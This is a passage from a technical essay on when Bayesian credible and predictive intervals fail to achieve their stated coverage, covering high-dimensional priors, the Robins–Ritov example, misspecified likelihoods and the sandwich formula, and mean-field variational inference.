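Now suppose there are many unknown means, each with its own 100 measurements and its own N(0, 1) prior, and every true mean is 3. Each separate 95 percent interval still covers its true mean 94.1 percent of the time. A credible ball is the set of all combinations of values within some distance of the posterior means, with the distance chosen so that the ball has 95 percent posterior probability. But it covers the truth only 86 percent of the time with 100 parameters, 47 percent with 1,000, and practically never with 10,000, even though that case has a million measurements in total. The prior pulls every estimate the same way, so the small biases accumulate while the random errors partly cancel.

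Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, showed that coverage can fail even when the truth is drawn from the prior. He studied an unknown smooth function, observed with noise at n points, under a normal prior on functions. For a function drawn from that prior, coverage tends to exceed the stated level, but with probability one it falls below any given positive number infinitely often as n grows.

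Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, explained this with a simpler model. It has infinitely many coefficients β₁, β₂, …, each observed with error variance 1/n, and the i-th has prior variance of, for example, 1/i². The size of a credible ball depends on the squared distance between the coefficients and their posterior means. Under the joint distribution of β and the data, one eighth of the variance of that squared distance comes from the bias due to shrinkage, which depends on β, and the rest comes from noise in the data. Once β is fixed, the bias no longer varies between data sets. A 95 percent ball then covers β about 96 percent of the time if the bias is average, but only about 73 percent of the time if the bias is three standard deviations above average. Freedman proved that for almost every β, the bias exceeds its average by more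 than any given number of standard deviations at infinitely many sample sizes.

This is consistent with the proof that coverage averages 95 percent over the prior. At any one sample size, only about 1 in 740 draws from the prior have a bias at least three standard deviations above average, and most draws have coverage slightly above 95 percent. The failure is therefore rare when the truth resembles a draw from the prior.

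A truth rougher than the prior implies causes much more trouble. Suppose the squared coefficients shrink like 1/i^1.5 instead of 1/i². With n = 10,000, the squared distance under the posterior is about 0.016, give or take 0.001, but the actual average is about 0.17, so the ball almost never covers the truth. If the truth is smoother than the prior implies, the ball is too large and almost always covers the truth. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) has theorems showing the same pattern for functions observed indirectly.

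Estimating the smoothness from the data does not guarantee coverage. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, analysed a method that chooses the prior's smoothness by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. They constructed true functions for which the method's coverage falls to zero along a sequence of growing sample sizes. These functions have long runs of zero coefficients followed by larger ones. When the data reveal only the coefficients up to the end of such a run, the method overestimates the function's smoothness and makes the credible ball too small.

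Szabó and colleagues also proved that the credible balls cover well after enlargement by a constant factor if the true function has a "polished tail", meaning that its coefficients beyond any point are not much larger in total than those just beyond it. Functions that fail this condition are unlikely under any of the priors. No method, Bayesian or frequentist, can guarantee coverage for functions of every smoothness and still give the smallest possible sets for the smooth ones. To do both, a method has to assume something about details too fine for the data to show.

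The problem also depends on what the analyst wants to know, since the theorem still holds for any fixed number of Freedman's coefficients. *Adaptive Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise* (2014) describes how Castillo and Nickl restored correct coverage for the whole function in large samples by measuring distance differently. Szabó and colleagues admire this construction but doubt that it measures the uncertainty in nonparametric estimates as people currently use them.

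### The Robins–Ritov example

In 1997 James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in which a reasonable prior gives a badly wrong answer to a question with a simple frequentist solution. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (Ritov, Bickel and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with a university survey. A statistician wants to know what share of students are first-born. The university chose its sample using detailed student records, and it tells her each student's probability of selection.

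Suppose the records distinguish so many kinds of student that the sample hardly ever includes two of the same kind. Students in half the kinds have a 75 percent chance of being selected and students in the other half have a 25 percent chance, with no visible pattern to which kinds have which chance. By coincidence, 75 percent of the students in the high-chance kinds are first-born, compared with 25 percent of the students in the others. The true share of first-born students is 50 percent, but in the sample it is 62.5 percent.

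The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool in survey sampling, corrects this by weighting each sampled student by the inverse of their probability of selection. If the university considers 1,000 students and samples about 500, the 95 percent interval typically runs from about 45 to 55 percent.

The Bayesian statistician has no reason to think that birth order is related to selection, so her prior treats them as unrelated. Her posterior then does not depend on the selection probabilities. If her prior treats all kinds of student alike, with an unknown common average, her interval runs from about 58 to 67 percent. This interval misses the true value, and a larger sample narrows it around the wrong one.

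No other analysis that ignores the selection probabilities could do better, because the sample would look the same if 62.5 percent of students of every kind were first-born. Only the known probabilities distinguish the two cases. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) credits Robins and Wasserman with the lesson that good frequentist performance here requires violating the likelihood principle, which says that the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data.

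One Bayesian reply is that the prior was far from neutral. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) argues that treating outcomes and selection as unrelated implies a strong belief that there is almost no selection bias. With 10,000 kinds of student and an independent uniform prior for the share of first-borns in each, the prior standard deviation of the bias is 0.14 percentage points. The actual bias is 12.5 points, almost 90 times that.

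That paper's remedy is to include the selection probability, or propensity score, in the model for the outcome. The statistician would then estimate 75 percent for one half of the kinds and 25 percent for the other, and get the right total. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) instead corrects the posterior with an estimated propensity score. If the share of first-borns varies smoothly enough with the records, the ordinary Bayesian estimate needs no remedy and can be better than Horvitz–Thompson.

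Ritov and colleagues accept that suitable priors exist but doubt that those priors express anyone's beliefs. Learning how the university chose its sample would not change what the statistician thinks about birth order. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, calls methods that use such priors frequentist procedures carried out with Bayesian technique. This is a fair criticism of priors as statements of belief, but where a prior came from matters little for calibration, and the propensity-score prior gives the better answer.

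### Vague is not the same as harmless

Analysts often try to avoid wrong priors by choosing very wide ones. This works for the normal mean. With four measurements and a true value of 3, using a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1 gives 95.0 percent coverage.

For a probability, the same choice can be a serious mistake. Analysts usually model probabilities through their log-odds. A N(0, 10²) prior on the log-odds puts about 65 percent of its mass on probabilities below 1 percent or above 99 percent, and only 17 percent between 10 and 90 percent, even though it looks vague. This is because a probability of 1 percent has log-odds of −4.6, less than half a standard deviation from the centre. The problem is worse in logistic regression. If the intercept and five coefficients each have this prior, then for a person one standard deviation from average on every predictor, 85 percent of the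 prior mass is below 1 percent or above 99 percent.

With 3 successes in 10 trials, the prior does little harm. The forecast for the next trial is about 30 percent, compared with 33 percent under a uniform prior on the probability. With no successes in 10 trials, the forecast is about 1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent under the uniform prior. The data rule out high probabilities but cannot distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, so the forecast depends heavily on the prior. If true probabilities are in fact uniform, the next trial after 10 failures succeeds 8.3 percent of the time, more than eight times as often as forecast.

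Formal rules for choosing uninformative priors can fail too. *Far from Asymptopia* applies Jeffreys's rule to a model with 26 parameters and 26 observations. The resulting prior pulls the posterior prediction about 20 standard deviations from the best fit.

A weakly informative prior uses general knowledge of the scale to rule out absurd values while leaving reasonable ones open. One choice for log-odds is N(0, 1.5²), which puts about 0.2 percent of its mass on the two extremes and gives a forecast of about 11 percent after no successes in 10 trials. That forecast is still wrong if the true probabilities are uniform, but by much less. Liu and colleagues caution that the best default depends on the model, so probably no single prior works well everywhere.

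A hierarchical model estimates the prior's centre and spread from several related groups, such as hospitals or trials. In the earlier example with 1,000 unknown means, the estimated centre would quickly settle near 3, not 0. This relies on the assumption that the groups are exchangeable, which can also be wrong. Ritov points out that under an exchangeable prior for thousands of parameters, the averages of the first and second halves are almost certain to be nearly equal, even if the analyst never meant to claim that. The survey statistician's prior with an unknown common average was hierarchical, and it failed for this reason. Having few groups also provides little information about the spread, so the prior on the spread matters a great deal, as in the small meta-analyses described earlier.

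## What is proved when the likelihood is wrong

When the likelihood is wrong, the posterior narrows around the pseudo-true parameter, the value that makes the model least wrong. The posterior's width can also be wrong, because it depends partly on the model's assumptions about noise. More data does not correct either problem.

### Why the posterior settles on a wrong model

Suppose a hospital counts its emergency admissions each day, and an analyst models the counts as Poisson. A Poisson distribution has one parameter, λ, which is both its mean and its variance. The true mean is 5, but admissions come in clusters and the true variance is 10, so no value of λ matches both.

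To compare λ = 5 with λ = 6, the analyst multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per day. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log[p(xᵢ | 5) / p(xᵢ | 6)]

A day with x admissions adds 1 − 0.182x to the sum. Since x averages 5, the average day adds 0.088 in favour of λ = 5. After 100 days the typical odds are about 7,000 to 1, and after 1,000 days about 10³⁸ to 1.

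In general, each day's data changes the log-odds between two parameter values, on average, by the difference in their expected log-likelihoods. A value's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is a constant minus its expected log-likelihood, so the log-odds move towards the value with the smaller divergence, by the difference between the two divergences. The pseudo-true parameter, θ*, has the smallest divergence, so the odds against any other value grow exponentially with the number of days. In the Poisson model, θ* is the true mean, 5.

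Infinitely many slightly worse values might together keep some of the probability, so comparing two values at a time does not prove that the posterior concentrates. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave conditions under which the posterior becomes confined to a limiting set of values. He also showed that this set can contain more than one point, in which case the posterior need not converge. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. The main requirements, on the prior and on the existence of suitable tests, resemble those of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, with θ* in place of the true value. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, notes that concentration can fail when mixtures of the model's distributions lie outside the model, as in a regression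 experiment by Grünwald and van Ommen.

The pseudo-true parameter may not be the quantity the analyst wants. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) quotes the econometrician Halbert White's 1982 warning that the estimator's limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". Suppose an instrument's readings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for 1 percent that come out as 100. An analyst who fits a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 gets a θ* of about 1. Her intervals for the mean shrink around 1 and eventually exclude 0, the centre of the good readings, and her 95 percent predictive intervals cover about 82 percent of new readings. Jewson traces this sensitivity to the log score, which grows without limit as the probability given to an observation approaches zero. A few observations to which the model gives almost no probability can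 therefore move θ* a long way.

### Why the intervals have the wrong width

Even when θ* is the right target, credible intervals for it can have the wrong coverage. Two quantities determine the error, and both are averages over the true distribution of the data, evaluated at θ*:

H = −E[∂² log p(X | θ)/∂θ²]

J = E[(∂ log p(X | θ)/∂θ)²]

H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood for one observation. J is the variance of its slope, which statisticians call the score.

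The posterior's width comes from H. With n observations, the log-likelihood near its peak θ̂ is approximately a parabola with curvature nH. The exponential of such a parabola is a normal density, so

posterior variance ≈ H⁻¹/n.

The actual error in θ̂ also depends on J. At the peak the scores add up to zero, and a first-order expansion around θ* gives θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ × (average score). The average score varies between data sets with variance J/n, so

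sampling variance of θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹/n.

This is the sandwich formula, named for the J between two copies of H⁻¹. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that with a wrong likelihood the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on θ̂, but with variance H⁻¹/n instead of the sandwich variance. The posterior is therefore centred correctly, but its intervals can be too narrow or too wide "to extreme amounts". If the likelihood is right, J equals H and the two variances agree, which gives the ordinary Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

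For Poisson counts, the score is x/λ − 1. If the true mean is μ and the true variance is c times the mean, then H = 1/μ and J = c/μ. The posterior variance is μ/n, while the sampling variance is cμ/n. A 95 percent interval therefore has limiting coverage

2Φ(1.96/√c) − 1.

| True variance ÷ true mean (c) | Limiting coverage of a 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 83.4% |
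| 4 | 67.3% |
| 10 | 46.5% |

The number of observations does not appear in the formula. If c is 4 and the mean is 5, the interval after 100 days is the estimate plus or minus 0.44, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.45. After 10,000 days these figures are 0.044 and 0.045, so the interval is a tenth as wide but misses just as often. The faulty logger in the coin example produced 83 percent coverage for the same reason, since recording each toss twice makes the true variance of the estimate twice what the model implies.

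This is a failure of the likelihood more than of Bayesian inference. A frequentist who computes standard errors from H alone gets the same interval. Unlike Bayesians, frequentists have a routine remedy, which is to estimate J from the data and use the sandwich formula. According to Bochkina, the sandwich variance is the lowest that an unbiased estimator can achieve when the true model is unknown. When c is 4, the Poisson posterior's standard deviation is therefore half the smallest that any such estimator could have.

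A model with the wrong likelihood can give intervals with the right coverage for one parameter and the wrong coverage for another. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and an analyst fits a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. In large samples, her 95 percent intervals for the mean have the right coverage, because the sampling variance of an average depends only on the variance of the data, which her model estimates correctly. Her 95 percent intervals for the variance have only 67.3 percent coverage, because the exponential's long right tail gives the sample variance a sampling variance of about 8/n, compared with 2/n for normal data.

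#### What the wrong width costs

Narrow intervals also lead to worse decisions. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proved that in large samples, decisions about θ* generally have lower frequentist risk (average loss over repeated data sets) if the analyst replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with the sandwich variance.

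Suppose the hospital must plan for a mean number of admissions, and planning too low causes nine times the loss of planning too high by the same amount. The best plan under any posterior is then its 90th percentile. If c is 4, the ordinary posterior has half the correct standard deviation, so the plan includes only half the safety margin it should, and the average loss is 26 percent higher than under the sandwich posterior. If errors in both directions cause the same loss, the best plan under either posterior is its centre, and the wrong width does not increase the loss.

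### Predictions from a wrong model

As the posterior narrows around θ*, averaging predictions over it becomes almost the same as using θ* alone. The plug-in estimate θ̂ also approaches θ*, so in a model with a fixed number of parameters and a single θ*, the Bayesian and plug-in predictions converge to the same wrong distribution.

In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example of a misspecified model, the analyst assumes that measurements are normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2 and she uses a flat prior.

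| Measurements | Plug-in coverage of the next measurement | Bayesian coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.9% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| 500 | 67.2% | 67.3% |

The target coverage for both methods is 95 percent. With five measurements, averaging over the posterior raises coverage by about four percentage points, but the wrong standard deviation lowers it by 28. With 500 measurements, averaging adds almost nothing.

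White, Bandy and Portone (2025) illustrate the same problem in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* by fitting a straight line to noisy data from a sine wave. As the number of observations rises from 15 to 50 to 250, the credible band for the line narrows and leaves out more of the wave. They warn that such bands are especially unreliable for extrapolation, a common use of physical models.

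How wrong the predictions are depends on which features of the data the model can match. In the waiting-time example, the fitted normal distribution has the correct mean and variance, and its 95 percent predictive interval, from −0.96 to 2.96, covers 94.8 percent of waiting times. A coverage check at the 95 percent level would show almost no error. Yet the model gives negative waiting times a probability of 16 percent. It would also badly mislead someone planning for rare long waits, because it gives waits longer than 4 a probability of 0.13 percent when their true frequency is 1.8 percent.

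#### When a mixture predicts better than any member

Averaging could give a lasting advantage if a mixture of the model's distributions is closer to the truth than any one of them. In the measurement example, every distribution in the model has a standard deviation of 1. If their means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, the mixture is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + 3 = 4, which is the true distribution. But the ordinary posterior concentrates on the mean 0 as data accumulate, so its predictions have a standard deviation of about 1 instead of the true 2.

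Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains why the ordinary posterior misses the better mixture. Let ρ be any set of weights on the parameter values. There are two ways to score it by log loss, the log score with its sign reversed:

average loss of the members = E_ρ[E[−log p(X | θ)]]

loss of the mixture = E[−log E_ρ[p(X | θ)]]

The inner expectation in the first line and the outer one in the second are over new data. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the mixture is never larger than the average loss of its members. The mixture's loss is the one that matters for prediction, but the ordinary posterior minimises an upper bound on the members' average loss. This bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives limits on future loss that hold with high probability. In large samples, minimising the bound concentrates the weight on θ*.

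In the measurement example, the best single member has a log loss of 2.92. The members of the ideal mixture have an average loss of 4.42, because most of them have means far from 0, but the mixture itself has a loss of 2.11. A rule that scores members one at a time will reject the members that give the mixture its low loss. Bayes' rule does this because its likelihood assumes that one value of θ produced all the data. Under that assumption, the evidence against a mean of 2, for instance, is overwhelming.

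Masegosa proved that the two goals agree only if no mixture predicts better than the best single member. This condition holds whenever the likelihood is right, because the best member is then the truth. It can also hold when the model is wrong. For example, if the true standard deviation were 0.5, mixing would only widen predictions that were already too wide.

His alternative uses a tighter bound, which subtracts a term for how much the models' predictions disagree. Minimising this bound favours varied sets of models, which may help explain why ensembles predict well. In tests with small neural networks on two sets of images, the new methods usually had lower log loss than standard variational ones. The exception was classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs, where no variational method beat a single fitted network. All the variational methods used mean-field approximations, so the tests do not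 show how well the exact posterior would have predicted.

A drawback of the mixture is that its weights do not describe uncertainty about θ*. Their variance would remain 3 even after a million measurements. In a model this simple, it is better to treat the standard deviation as unknown, which improves the predictions and also makes the intervals for the mean correct. Masegosa's argument matters more for models that are harder to repair, such as large neural networks.

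### Overconfidence about which model is right

Analysts often compare several models and give each a posterior probability. When all the models are wrong, those probabilities can become extreme even if the data favour none of them.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows this with a fair coin and two wrong models, which put the chance of heads at 40 and 60 percent. The models start with equal probabilities and are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 percent model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. The lead is zero on average, but its standard deviation after n tosses is √n, so its size tends to grow. After 1,000 tosses the standard deviation is about 32, and a lead of 32 heads gives odds of about 430,000 to 1.

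Both models keep a probability between 1 and 99 percent only if the numbers of heads and tails differ by 11 or less. This happens in 27 percent of data sets with 1,000 tosses, 9 percent with 10,000, and under 1 percent with a million. In the limit, one model gets a probability of 1 and the other 0, and each model is equally likely to get the 1. Berk's limiting set has two points in this case. Equal weights on the two models would give the next toss the correct 50 percent chance of heads, but the posterior prediction moves to either 40 or 60 percent.

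The 60 percent model predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, so 516 heads, a lead of 32, is not good evidence for it in any ordinary sense. The count is more than five standard deviations too low. The other model fits even worse, and posterior probabilities only compare the models with each other. Checking each model against the data would reject both.

If one of two wrong models is slightly closer to the truth, the posterior will favor it with enough data, but can be overconfident even at large sample sizes before then. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40 percent model with a 42 percent one, which is closer to the truth than the 60 percent model. With 1,000 tosses, the 60 percent model gets a posterior probability above 99 percent in 14.8 percent of data sets. That share stays above 1 percent for every sample size from 36 to 11,611.

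The probabilities behave less badly when the best versions of the competing models make the same predictions. Yang and Zhu's example is a balance with no bias. One model assumes the bias is negative and the other assumes it is positive, so both approach the truth as the bias approaches zero. If the models assume the right amount of measurement noise, the probability of either model is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across large data sets, so it is above 99 percent or below 1 percent in 2 percent of them. If they assume a quarter of the true noise variance, this happens in about 24 percent of them.

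#### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain overconfidence in phylogenetics, where biologists infer evolutionary trees from genetic sequences. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, using 739 sites in the DNA of five ape species, gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Biologists now often report the probability of a branch only when it is below 100 percent, because most are 100 percent. Some of these probabilities must be wrong, since the same data can give near-certain support to conflicting trees under different models of evolution.

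In one simulation, four species split from a common ancestor at the same moment, so none of the three possible trees was better than the others. Sites in the simulated DNA evolved at different rates, but the analysis assumed a single rate. As the sequences got longer, the analysis usually gave almost all the probability to one of the three trees, and the favored tree varied at random. In another simulation, one tree was correct but had a very short internal branch. With 10,000 sites, the analysis gave the true tree less than 1 percent probability in 25 percent of data sets, and gave a wrong tree more than 99 percent probability in 16.6 percent of them.

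The extreme probabilities could also arise because neighbouring sites evolve together, so that the data contain less information than the model assumes, but Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause. If it were, the probabilities should be most extreme in protein-coding genes, whose sites depend on one another most, but they are more extreme in noncoding DNA. The simulations show that equally wrong models are enough to cause the problem, but not how much of the overconfidence in published trees they explain.

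Adding the omitted true model, a fair coin, to the comparison solves the coin problem. The equivalent for trees is to allow several species to split at the same moment, but biologists may find such splits implausible, and the results become very sensitive to the prior probability given to them. The bootstrap, which refits the models to resampled data, is less extreme in the coin example, but its support for each model is still spread evenly between 0 and 1 across large data sets rather than staying near 50 percent.

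Analysts can also compare models by how well they predict, without asking which one is true. *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach from Müller's work on the sandwich posterior. In the coin example, the two models have the same expected log score, so they would tie on true predictive risk.

### A defence of the ordinary posterior

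Bissiri, Holmes and Walker argued in 2016 that Bayes' rule can be justified without assuming that the likelihood is right. As Jewson explains, the posterior is the distribution q over parameter values that minimises

E_q[−log p(data | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the average log loss on the data, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior. If the sum of these terms is the right way to measure both fit to the data and closeness to the prior, the posterior is the best compromise between them.

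One reason to choose this divergence is that updating on the data in two batches then gives the same result as updating on all of it at once. One reason to choose the log score is that it is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability, or density, given to what happened. An analyst who accepts both reasons can use the posterior to learn about θ* without believing her model.

The argument does not guarantee coverage. Multiplying the log loss by a constant leaves θ* unchanged but alters the width of the posterior. For the hospital with c = 4, giving the log loss a quarter of its usual weight would double the posterior standard deviation and raise coverage from 67.3 to 95 percent. The usual weight of 1 gives the right coverage if the likelihood is right, but that guarantee is lost under misspecification. A posterior with a different weight is called a power posterior, and no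 single weight works for every parameter. In the waiting-time example, the mean needs a weight of 1 and the variance needs a weight of a quarter. Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023) note in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* that credible sets can still cover too often or too rarely when a different loss function replaces the log loss.

The argument also does not resolve Masegosa's objection. The first term of the sum is the average loss of the individual members, and choosing a distribution to minimise it can mean rejecting a mixture that predicts much better.

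## What is proved when the posterior is approximated by a simpler family

When variational inference uses the mean-field family, which treats all parameters as independent, intervals for single parameters are usually too narrow, and more data does not correct this. Prediction intervals can be too narrow or too wide. In models with a few parameters, the error in predicting the next observation fades as data accumulate, but in large neural networks it may not.

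### Which way the divergence points

Variational inference chooses the distribution q in the family that minimises

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ | data)].

The posterior contains the unknown constant p(data), but this constant does not depend on q. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as minimising the sum in Bissiri, Holmes and Walker's argument, the average log loss on the data plus KL(q ‖ prior), but only over the family instead of over all distributions. (Machine-learning papers reverse the sign and maximise the result, which they call the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.)

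The divergence is an average over q, so a region matters only if q puts probability there. Putting probability where the posterior has almost none increases the divergence a lot, while leaving out a region where the posterior is large increases it only a little. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks at −5 and 5, each with standard deviation 1, and the family contains only normal distributions. A normal distribution that covers only one peak has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. One with the same mean and variance as the posterior covers both peaks, but also the empty region between them, and has a divergence of 3.7. Variational inference therefore fits one peak and misses half the posterior.

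The opposite divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the posterior and reverses the ranking. Its value is 24 for the single peak and 0.94 for the wide distribution. Analysts rarely minimise this version because they cannot compute the averages it requires.

### Two correlated parameters

If the posterior is normal, the mean-field answer has a simple formula. Let Λ be the precision matrix, the inverse of the posterior covariance matrix, and let sᵢ be the variance that q gives to parameter i. As Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, show, the best q has the same mean as the posterior, and the part of the divergence that depends on sᵢ is

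½(Λᵢᵢ sᵢ − log sᵢ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

sᵢ = 1/Λᵢᵢ.

This is the variance that parameter i would have if all the others were known. It is never larger than the parameter's actual posterior variance, and if any parameters are correlated, it is smaller for at least one of them.

For two parameters with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, each diagonal entry of the precision matrix is 1/(1 − 0.9²), so the mean-field variance is 0.19.

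| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Exact posterior probability in the mean-field 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parameter | 1 | 0.19 | 60.7% |
| Their sum | 3.8 | 0.38 | 46.5% |
| Their difference | 0.2 | 0.38 | 99.3% |

The positive correlation makes the sum more uncertain and the difference less uncertain. The mean-field approximation leaves out the correlation, so it gives both the same variance. A prediction that depends on the sum is overconfident, and one that depends on the difference is underconfident.

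The intervals for single parameters get worse as more parameters share the correlation. If every pair has correlation 0.9, the mean-field variance falls towards a tenth of the true variance as the number of parameters grows. Margossian and Saul prove that, in the same limit, the error per parameter in entropy, a measure of a distribution's overall uncertainty, goes to zero. An approximation can therefore score well on an overall measure even when the interval for every parameter is much too narrow.

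### Too wide where the data are

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that mean-field inference commonly makes predictions underconfident, although many textbooks describe it simply as overconfident. For linear regression with a correct likelihood and a correct prior that has the same variance for every coefficient, they prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance of the predicted mean is at least as large as the exact variance.

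This happens because the data reduce uncertainty most in the directions in which the inputs vary most. In the example above, most of the inputs varied in the direction of the difference, so the data determine the difference well, and predictions for similar new inputs depend mostly on it. If each coefficient had a prior variance of 2, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs would be 1.81 times the exact variance.

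Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages exactly 1 over the principal axes of the posterior. In the example, the ratios are 0.1 for the sum and 1.9 for the difference. With many parameters, the average can stay at 1 even if the approximation is very underconfident in one direction, because it is slightly overconfident in many others. Suppose the training inputs all lie on a line at equal angles to the axes, the prior variance is 1 in every direction, and the data reduce the exact variance along that line to 0.01. With two parameters, the mean-field variance along the line is 0.02. With 1,024 parameters it is 0.91, close to the prior variance, because each sᵢ is the average of one high precision and 1,023 low ones.

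Multiplying the mean-field variances by a temperature below 1 reduces the excess variance near the data but makes predictions far from the data more overconfident, so no single temperature corrects both errors. In Odgers and colleagues' tests on real regression problems with 500 basis functions, the temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for inputs like the training data and often above 1 for unfamiliar ones.

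### Choosing a different divergence

Another possible remedy is to keep the independent parameters and change the measure of closeness. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove a limit on how much this can achieve. If the posterior has correlations, an approximation without them can match at most one of the following:

- the variance of each parameter
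- the diagonal of the precision matrix
- the generalised variance, which is the determinant of the covariance matrix and measures the overall volume of the distribution

This holds for any method of choosing the approximation, and for posteriors that are not normal, provided that their covariances exist.

For normal posteriors, Margossian and colleagues also rank several divergences by the variances they produce. The Rényi divergences form a family between the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, with an order α between 0 and 1. The score-based divergences compare the slopes of the log densities. These are the results for the two correlated parameters:

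| Divergence minimised | Variance of each parameter (exact: 1) | Variance of the sum and of the difference (exact: 3.8 and 0.2) | What it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, averaged over q | 0.10 | 0.21 | None of the three |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 0.19 | 0.38 | Precisions |
| Rényi, α = ½ | 0.44 | 0.87 | Generalised variance |
| KL(p ‖ q) | 1 | 2 | Variances |
| Score-based, averaged over p | 1.81 | 3.62 | None of the three |

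The fourth row gives correct intervals for both parameters, but its variance for the difference is ten times too large. It is therefore the better choice for reporting single coefficients, but not for predictions from the difference, where the usual KL(q ‖ p) does better. The score-based divergences can also fail completely, with variances that collapse to zero or grow without limit. The closely related Fisher divergence has no fixed place in the ranking. *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (2025) shows that with three parameters, whether it gives larger variances than the score-based divergence depends on the correlations.

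### What more data corrects

*Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proves how variational posteriors behave in large samples, whether or not the likelihood is right. Its basic theorem covers independent observations and a fixed number of parameters. The theorem's conditions on the prior and the likelihood resemble those of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, with the pseudo-true parameter θ* in place of the true value. It also requires that the log prior density not curve too sharply and that the software find the best member of the family, not just a local optimum.

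Under these conditions, the mean-field posterior concentrates on θ*, just as the exact posterior does. Near θ* it approaches a normal distribution with the same centre as the exact posterior and variances 1/Λᵢᵢ. Both distributions narrow at the same rate, so more data does not correct the ratio of their widths. If the likelihood is right and two parameters have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the coverage of mean-field 95 percent intervals for either one tends to 60.7 percent. *Bend to Mend* (Liu and Li, 2025) recalibrates variational posteriors to correct this undercoverage.

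Predictions do improve with more data. Suppose the two parameters have posterior variances of 1/n, still with correlation 0.9, and the next outcome is their sum plus noise with variance 1. The mean-field 95 percent predictive interval contains the outcome 91.1 percent of the time when n is 10, 94.6 percent when n is 100, and 95.0 percent when n is 1,000. The mean-field 95 percent interval for the sum contains it only 46.5 percent of the time at every n, but as n grows, this error soon becomes too small to notice next to the noise in a single outcome.

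Wang and Blei's second theorem extends this result to wrong likelihoods. As the data grow, the distance between the variational and exact predictive distributions becomes negligible compared with the distance between the exact predictive distribution and the truth. They conclude that, to get good predictions, one should improve the model before improving the approximation.

That advice is good for single predictions but less safe for totals and averages, because noise averages out and parameter error does not. With n = 100, the mean-field interval for the average of the next 100 outcomes would contain that average only 71 percent of the time.

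Their two simulations used deliberately wrong models. In the first, they fitted a Poisson model, which allows too little variation, to counts generated from a negative binomial model with ten groups. They compared mean-field inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. As the groups grew from 50 to 20,000 members, the two methods reached similar distances from θ* and similar predictive log scores. In the second, they fitted a 10-topic model to documents simulated with 15 topics, and the two methods performed about equally well once there were 200 documents. Both simulations support the theorems about location and prediction, but neither measured the coverage of intervals.

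#### Narrow intervals that do not undercover

Wang and Blei also remark that when the likelihood is wrong, a variational posterior narrower than the exact one need not have low coverage, because the exact intervals may be too wide. Suppose two regression coefficients have a posterior correlation of 0.5, so the mean-field variance is 0.75 times the exact one. If the true noise variance is also 0.75 times what the analyst assumed, her exact 95 percent intervals cover 97.6 percent of the time and her mean-field intervals cover 95 percent. But if the true noise variance is twice what she assumed, both errors make the mean-field intervals too narrow, and they cover 77 percent of the time, compared with 83.4 percent for the exact ones. Since the analyst doesn't know the true noise variance, she cannot rely on the two errors cancelling.

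When there are many parameters, mean-field intervals are not guaranteed to be narrower than the exact intervals for every quantity, even if the model is correct. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) describes a regression in which the exact intervals have 95 percent coverage. The mean-field variance does not converge to the right value, and mean-field coverage can be above or below 95 percent.

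### Networks with more parameters than data

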